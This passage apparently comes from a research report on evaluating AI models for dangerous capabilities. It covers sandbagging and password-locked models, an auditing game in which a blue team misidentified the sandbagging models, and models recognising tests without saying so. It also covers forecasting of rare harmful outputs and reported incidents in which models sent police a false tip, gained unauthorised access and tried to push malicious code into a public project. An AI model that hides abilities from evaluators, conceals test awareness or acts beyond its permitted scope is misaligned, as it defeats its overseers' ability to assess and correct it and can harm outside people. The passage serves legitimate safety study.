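In the running example, more testing can overcome these disagreements. Someone whose starting odds or loss ratio is ten times another person's needs only about 2,300 more clean prompts to reach the same decision. Even at a loss ratio of one million, the evaluator would need only 9,216 clean prompts in total. That seems far too few for a decision about a possible catastrophe. The number is so low because the calculation assumes that a capable model would show the capability on 1 prompt in 1,000.

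Suppose instead that the evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a model with the capability would hide it from every prompt. However many clean prompts she collects, her odds that the model has the capability will never fall below 1 to 495. The company can still release the model at L = 100, but not at L = 1,000. Clean prompts could justify release at that higher loss ratio only if she put the chance of such concealment below about 1 in 10. She can't check that lower figure with prompts that a concealing model would also answer harmlessly, so she needs separate evidence about whether her test would detect a hidden capability.

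## Would the tests have found the capability if it were there?

Researchers can check whether a test would find a hidden ability by trying it on a model in which they have deliberately hidden one. In such experiments, prompting often failed to bring out the ability, but training the model on a few correct answers usually succeeded.

### Unlocking an ability by training

A password-locked model does a task well only when its prompt contains a certain password. Its performance with the password shows that it has the ability, so evaluators can use the model as a positive control for elicitation methods that don't use the password.

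In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models' abilities in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code behind a password. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers then trained them on correct answers without using the password. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a worked solution.

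When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on example answers from a weaker model, many of them wrong, the locked models improved but often stayed well below their real level. This matters for tests of very capable models, because perhaps nobody can write correct examples of a task that only the model can do. If testers can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the correct answers it happens to produce. This often worked too, but it could fail when the locked model almost never got an answer right, since there was hardly anything to reward.

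*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the models not to refuse requests, and training them on correct answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that train the model were generally the most effective. In its own experiments, some planted concealment withstood reinforcement learning, but training on correct examples soon undid it.

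### Five models, two of them sandbagging

All of these researchers knew which models were hiding something, which an evaluator with a new model would not know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tried to reproduce the evaluator's position by dividing themselves into two teams.

The red team trained five models and chose the tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, meaning that they did worse than they could on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, although Baobab and Maple had odd habits such as switching languages mid-answer. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging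 model and at most 50% to each benign one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

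| Model | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team could not win without giving at least 90% to some models, so the rules probably led it to overstate its probabilities. But the rules do not explain why it accused the wrong models.

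The blue team had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. Mahran's theorem about what evaluators can perceive allows for this, and Cedar shows that it can happen with a real model and a determined team. The benign models, however, often looked suspicious. The red team had padded Yew, a small model, to look larger, so the blue team expected more from it and took ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deliberate failure. Prompting was also misleading, because it improved some benign models more than Cedar, sometimes with text unrelated to the task.

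A detector trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests. But it also raised false alarms on other models, and the blue team did not trust it enough to act on its results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research in which the performance of such detectors varied from model to model and carried over poorly from one type of deception to another.

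For each test, the blue team trained Cedar on one correct answer from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose above even the level it reached with the password. But the team ran out of time before it could do this for the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. It trained Oak on two other tests and saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, so it lowered its probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers trained Oak on one correct solution to a hacking challenge, and its score on those challenges rose by 35 percentage points.

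A single correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Training the models not to refuse requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered none of the hidden capability in this one.

An earlier trial game used simpler models and only 40 person-hours. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and accused no benign models, but the red team had made only a token effort. How often a test misses a hidden ability seems to depend on the test and, to a great extent, on how well the ability is hidden.

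### Why an ability is easier to recover than to catch in hiding

To recover hidden abilities, testers can train every model on correct examples and use the resulting scores, without knowing which models were holding back. To identify sandbagging, however, they have to work out why a model's score rose, because benign models also improve with training.

One example raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, nearly as much as the 13 points the password added to Oak's score on the hacking challenges. A rise of this size might mean that the model had been hiding an ability, that it had never understood what the task required, or that the example had taught it something. At noughts and crosses, one example took most of the models close to a perfect score, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Training also raised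 Oak's score by 35 points, much more than the password did, so it must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

The reason a model improves after training on one example may not matter much for a decision about release. If one example is enough to make the model good at a dangerous task, anyone who has an example and can train the model can do the same. If outsiders can't train the model, and the example taught it something new, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards, but that is usually less harmful than missing the capability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers use training to elicit capabilities rather than wait for a reliable way to detect sandbagging. They still want better detection, because a developer would respond differently to a model that deliberately deceived it than to one that misunderstood the instructions.

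However, the training example has to come from a task on which the model is hiding its ability. Cedar was sandbagging broadly, so training on almost any of the tests improved its scores on the others, but this did not work for Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one kind of locked problem unlocked other kinds, even those behind a different password, but that examples from outside the locked tasks were not very effective. An evaluator who worries about pathogen design therefore can't count on harmless biology questions to reveal the ability. She may need correct examples of the dangerous work itself, which are hazardous to produce and may not exist.

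### Whether models hold back without being trained to

In all of these experiments, researchers made the model hide its capability. To sandbag on its own, a model would need to recognise that it was being tested and respond by underperforming convincingly.

Models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular score on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hiding what they knew. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to give worse answers than it could and to hide that it was doing so. Monitoring systems rarely caught it, according to MindStudio, a software company that summarised the results. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag on request, but it doesn't show whether Astra would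 do so unasked. Still, developers should be cautious about taking reassurance from monitors that find no sandbagging.

There is also good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best in its family. The latest of these was from early 2026, so current models may well do better.

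Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how often a model would recognise a test without being asked, reasoning that a model that can't recognise one when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, but a model that hides its abilities might also hide that it can recognise a test.

Models do not always say so when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned aloud about tests more often than GPT-5.5 had, according to the news site Forkast.

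*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. In each one, a pattern of internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as before. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that it knew about the test, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers did contain one. Test questions also differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, so the pattern may reflect those differences rather than a belief that someone is testing the model. Still, an evaluator who reads only a model's answers can't assume that it hasn't noticed the test just because it doesn't mention it.

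The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied one model's answers to 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made it suspect a test. It refused 35% of the time when it said nothing about a test, 43% when it thought someone was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought someone was testing its safety. Inserting such thoughts into the model's reasoning also changed how often it complied, although the paper contradicts itself about the direction. A higher refusal rate is a manageable problem for a capability test because testers can see refusals and leave them out, which they can't do with answers the model deliberately got wrong.

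Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open-weight reasoning models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that models' ability to recognise a test varies independently of their ability to act on that recognition. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore be no more likely than others to sandbag on them.

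Most of this research examines whether models behave better when they notice a test, rather than whether they hide abilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to the evaluator's problem. It gives a model harmless tasks, sometimes with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and trains the model on documents that make the note believable. The scores without the note show what the model can do, so a drop when the note is present would reveal sandbagging. Developers could run a similar comparison on each new model before relying on its null results, though a model might recognize that the note is false and still sandbag on a real evaluation.

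### Tests that do not try hard enough

A test can also miss a capability that the model is not hiding, if the testers use an old model, turn off its reasoning or give it no tools. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared models on an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time, a larger gap than the 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested model and the best available one was growing by about 4 points a year.

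The 10-point figure depends on estimates of when the researchers ran their tests, because only 18% of the papers with full text available gave a test date. Among the 746 papers that gave one and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same in both figures. About half of the abstracts also stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

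These are mostly academic papers, so we can't infer much from their lag behind the best model about developers, who normally test their own newest one. The audit's findings about settings are more relevant. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was turned on. In the others, readers can't tell whether a failure was due to the model or the settings. Small losses can also add up. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of a test with nine features, such as tools and reasoning, each working at 90% of its potential. If the effects multiply, the testers see only 39% of the model's full performance. In practice, one feature can partly make up for another, as the audit acknowledges. The audit also did not repeat any of the evaluations, so it can't show how many of the reported failures would become successes with better elicitation.

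After a release, many more people can try to improve on the developer's elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was already in public use when Google's researchers raised its score on buffer overflows. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound and explain how they obtained it. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should do this elicitation beforehand, because it can't control the model afterwards. It should also let independent groups try methods that it can't run itself.

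Cases like GPT-4 Turbo's can't show how often tests miss capabilities, since null results that stand attract less attention.

### From experiments to a miss rate

In the running example, a capable model has a 1 in 5 chance of hiding its ability from every prompt. Clean prompts alone therefore can't bring the odds that the model is capable below 1 to 495, which is too high for release at a loss ratio of 1,000. Suppose the evaluator now trains the model on correct examples of the task and it still fails. If such training exposes half of all capabilities that models hide from prompts, the odds can fall to 1 to 990, which is almost low enough. If it exposes 90% of them, the odds can fall to 1 to 4,950. To get the odds low enough for release, she needs a method that she can trust to expose slightly more than half of these hidden capabilities.

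The auditing game falls just short of giving her this. Training worked on both sandbagging models, but even if those two were a random sample of the models she is worried about, she could be 95% confident only that the method works more than about 22% of the time. An experiment with five models would not be expensive, and five successes would raise this figure to about 55%, enough for the company to release the model.

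Taylor and colleagues accept that their results give no general detection rate for sandbagging. The two games used only ten models between them, and the red team built both of the final game's sandbagging models from the same one, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests had clear right answers, unlike open-ended research. Only one blue team took part, so nobody can tell how much of its poor result was due to its methods and how much to its judgement.

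Planted concealment may also be easier to undo than concealment that arises in ordinary training. A password-locked model may follow a simple rule about when to do badly, while a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might adapt when testers tried to train the behaviour away, for instance by performing well on the training examples and still sandbagging elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues found a small sign of this kind of difference in very simple models. Models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later, although all of them eventually unlocked.

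But planted concealment could be harder to detect than concealment a model devises itself. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to do badly, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to decide for itself whether to sandbag, on which questions and by how much might reveal this in its reasoning, at least while models still do much of their reasoning in words. If both differences are real, the auditing game overstates how well training recovers a hidden ability and how easily a sandbagging model can escape detection by people who read its transcripts.

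## Can behaviour too rare to appear in testing be predicted?

A model can pass a dangerous-capability test without hiding anything if it does the dangerous thing very rarely. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, would miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses 98% of the time. That behaviour would be expected ten times in a million uses. Ruling out this rate would take about 300,000 prompts that don't produce the behaviour, and rarer behaviours would take millions.

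Some researchers try to predict rare behaviour from small tests in which it never appears. This is possible because a model that gives a harmless answer may still have come close to giving a harmful one.

### Measuring near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model shows the behaviour when given that query. Two queries might both get harmless answers even if this probability is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a trillion for the other. A tester who records only the answers can't tell the two queries apart.

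The tester can measure the difference without the model ever writing a harmful answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. To find the probability of a particular harmful answer, the tester supplies that answer and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer had three tokens with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, its probability would be 1 in a million.

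This calculation takes little compute, but it covers only one exact wording of a harmful answer, which could be phrased in many ways. The alternative is to ask the model the same query hundreds of times and count the harmful answers. This covers every wording, but it takes much more compute and can't measure very small probabilities.

The evaluator with 520 clean prompts could learn something from these measurements. Her assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that one prompt in 1,000 always elicits the capability and the rest never do, or that every prompt elicits it once in 1,000 tries. Her test is equally likely to miss the capability in both cases. But in the first case she needs new prompts to find it, while in the second she could find it by repeating any one of her prompts a few thousand times. Jones and colleagues' method is for cases in between, where elicitation probabilities vary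 widely across prompts and the higher ones in the test set hint at how high others might be.

### Extending the line

The more queries people send, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a fairly regular way, which lets them forecast it. They convert each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

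The score rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If ψₙ is the score that one query in *n* reaches, the line is

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that fit best. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should reach, and reversing the conversion turns this back into a probability.

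The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight at high enough scores.

A simplified example uses only two of the ten points. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) and the tenth highest is 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly what a tester could expect as the highest of 100. So a tenfold increase in queries, from 100 to 1,000, shrank the exponent by a quarter, from 12 to 9. A straight line means the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each further tenfold increase.

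| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 trillion | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300 | forecast |

The tester would almost certainly have seen 1,000 harmless answers. Yet a million queries are forecast to include one that produces the harmful answer once in 6,300 tries. Someone who found that query could keep asking it until it gave the harmful answer.

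Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability the worst-query risk. They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

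### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed far more queries than the forecasts were based on. In the misuse experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information about each of 19 substances. The researchers treated a small part of each set as the test and a much larger part as later use. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a company gives a model to specialise it for a job. In its multiple-choice questions, one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off.

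They compared the straight line, which is fitted to only the ten highest scores, with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Test queries | Later queries | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
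| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | rest of the set | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Across the settings in the first row, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The better-known figure of 86% is for misuse forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 later ones. In the first row's settings, the straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

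The first row is less reassuring than the 72% suggests. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts had errors of at most one power of ten, the errors in the others must have averaged at least 3.5, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors probably made little practical difference, since it hardly matters whether a probability is 1 in a trillion or 1 in a billion. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below 0.02. But a developer can't allow for forecasting errors just by assuming that the true risk is ten times the forecast.

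The error for misaligned choices is small because a model choosing between only two options often has a substantial probability of picking either. This leaves less room for a forecast to be wrong by a large factor. When Jones and colleagues kept only the questions on which no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the error rose to 0.19. These are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

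In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues came closer to real use by counting harmful answers in any wording. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries, at least 100 times each. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by 0.17 on average. They also predicted whether any query would produce harmful answers more than half the time, and 75% of those predictions were right. They excluded substances for which at least one of the first 100 queries had already passed that halfway mark.

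### What the line can miss

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A developer can try to ensure this for ordinary users by testing on past queries or running a small public trial. Attackers are harder to represent. Those in these experiments wrote their queries without seeing the model's replies, whereas real attackers can learn from each refusal and improve the next query. In an afternoon, they may find a query that random sampling would take millions of tries to reach.

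The line could also bend beyond the range of the experiments. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they started from, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to work further out, but they have not tested it there.

A more serious problem is that the dangerous behaviour may have a trigger that the test queries lack. If one query in 50,000 contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from queries without the trigger, and the line describes only the risk from such queries. A model that recognised test queries and concealed its ability on them would distort the forecast in the same way.

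Instead of forecasting harmful behaviour, testers can search for it by improving prompts step by step or by training the model. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in use, and can miss behaviour if testers look in the wrong place. A developer could sensibly use both methods, since they are likely to fail for different reasons.

### Probabilities near one in a billion

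Wu and Hilton (2024) had already studied a more basic version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a known source. Ordinary sampling fails when the property is very rare, because the estimate will almost always be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

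"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies a very simple behaviour, in which a small language model rates one particular token as the most likely to come next. The researchers ran about four billion random inputs through each model to find the true probabilities, then tested how well methods that need less computation could estimate them. One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for the fact that those inputs were not chosen at random. Another method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts to simulate many more inputs than the model actually processed.

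*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested both approaches on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, as ordinary testing would. The recombination method avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they may not be.

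Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. If one in ten simulated patterns of internal activity gets some way towards producing the token, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the patterns that are furthest from producing the token and makes varied copies of the rest. Its estimates were less biased, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the simulated patterns did not match the model's real activity closely enough.

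The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. Their own method usually scored better when they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, but the recombination method could score better when they penalised underestimates much more. A developer worried about a catastrophe might therefore prefer the recombination method, which usually overestimates the risk. The models in these experiments had at most four layers, and the behaviour was a single token, so we can't yet conclude that either method would work for a long, dangerous answer from a leading model.

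Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to that goal. It estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to one fixed query. The method alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. An answer that the original model was a million times less likely to give counts for one millionth. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to give a harmful answer. The method could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need without restricting those probabilities to one exact wording.

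### A flattering update

Real failures show whether rarity is the main reason tests miss problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the mistake that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery.

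OpenAI's account gives no rate for the flattery, but users noticed it within days and posted many examples, so it can't have been very rare. A few hundred suitable prompts would probably have revealed it. Forecasting would not have helped, because nobody had chosen to forecast it.

### A false tip to the police

In other cases, the unwanted behaviour occurred during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

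Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a web form. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later.

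Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs. To calculate a rate, readers would need to know how many similar opportunities the models had and how many other cases nobody has found. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block an unexpected one. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

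### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more alarming surprise in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says AISI was testing how well models could find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' usual cyber safeguards to see the most they could do. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, and was not testing whether they would.

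AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5. The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore 21%. A 95% interval that treats the runs as independent is about 11% to 35%, but they were not independent, because some agents found and used material that another had left online. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve in the intended way, but they don't fully explain the behaviour, which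 also occurred in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

The other five models had no such incidents in a total of 44 runs, or about nine runs each if AISI divided them equally. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident, so these results are only modestly reassuring about any one model.

Nobody was monitoring the evaluation for this kind of behaviour as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

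The behaviour was common in this test but might be extremely rare in ordinary use, where people seldom give a model both a very hard hacking task and internet access. Even an accurate forecast based on a million ordinary conversations could therefore have missed it. Such situations can then become common if people start using the model in a new way.

None of these incidents was the kind of failure that Jones and colleagues try to predict, in which a behaviour that testers are already looking for appears only because people send many more queries. That doesn't show that such failures are uncommon, because they are less likely to become public than a chatbot that flatters everyone. If one user in ten million receives a usable weapon design, that user is unlikely to report it.

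### Watching for rare behaviour in use

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue forecasting after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probabilities as real queries arrive, and estimate how many more queries the model could handle before the risk became too high. Using real queries would reduce the problem of unrepresentative test queries. The developer could also release the model gradually, checking each forecast before allowing more people to use it.

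Monitoring can also measure rates too low for most tests to detect. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or 1 in 500,000. This figure includes only the dishonesty that the monitoring detected.

A search of past test records can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found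 a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. These rates differ almost entirely because of which transcripts Anthropic counted, so neither measures how often Claude would do this if it had internet access during a hacking exercise.

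The wider search found the first four incidents again but no others as serious. Those four are therefore a kind of positive control for the search. If they were a random sample of such incidents, finding all four would give 95% confidence that the search finds more than about 47% of them. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider search, so they provide little evidence about how well it would find a different kind of incident.

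## How easily could the model have had the capability?

The evaluator in the running example might base her 1% starting probability on how the company trained the model or how the model compares with earlier ones. The same kind of evidence is also relevant to whether she meets the safety condition, because it concerns how easily the model could have had the capability. Sometimes this evidence is strong enough to make a test unnecessary.

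### A model that cannot hear

Balesni and colleagues point out that we can tell from GPT-2's architecture and training data that it can't process audio. A test that found no such ability would add almost no evidence. GPT-2 takes in only text. Someone could write out a recording as a list of numbers, but one second of speech takes thousands of numbers, and GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time. It was also trained on web pages, which would hardly have taught it to interpret such lists.

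In 2023 researchers built systems that describe sounds by adding parts to language models that can't process audio on their own, without changing the models themselves. In *Prefix tuning for automated audio captioning* (2023), an added component extracts features from a recording, and two further networks convert them into a form that the language model can treat as the start of a text. The researchers trained only the added parts. *Training Audio Captioning Models without Audio* (2023) uses a similar design with an unchanged GPT-2, and trains the connecting part on written captions alone.

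Whether a model could easily have had a capability depends on which changes we count as small. These might include a little more training, a switch to a sibling model or the next version, or better tools. More training on text would not have let GPT-2 handle audio. Its successor, GPT-3, couldn't handle audio either, but GPT-4o, released five years after GPT-2, could. The right tools alone were enough to let GPT-2 handle audio.

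Which changes to the model matter depends on what the evaluator claims and who can make the change. If an attacker retrains the model next year and gives it the capability, the evaluator's belief that this year's model lacks it is still true, but if she claimed that no attacker could get the capability out of the model, she was wrong. Easy retraining is also indirect evidence that the model could easily have had the capability already, because if a few hours of training would supply it, slightly different training data might have done so. The next version of the model matters most under Williamson's broader form of the safety condition, which also counts errors about similar models.

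### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous capability by removing dangerous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a second program to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training.

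The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They had to fix the questions first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model did better on the biology questions, and it is a good positive control because it differs from the filtered models in little except its training data.

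O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. They changed the models in several ways to see whether the knowledge would return.

| Change | Model with filtered data | Model with circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on Wikipedia text | Still lacks the knowledge | Knowledge soon returns |
| Retraining on text about biological threats | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
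| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Resists answering |
| Retraining and supplying the passage | Defence fails | Defence fails |

An evaluator could correctly say that the filtered model lacks the knowledge and would still lack it after ordinary retraining, but not that the model is unable to use the knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if attackers can find the information with a search tool, they could also read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for plain facts, but less reassuring if the model can apply what it reads much better than a novice can.

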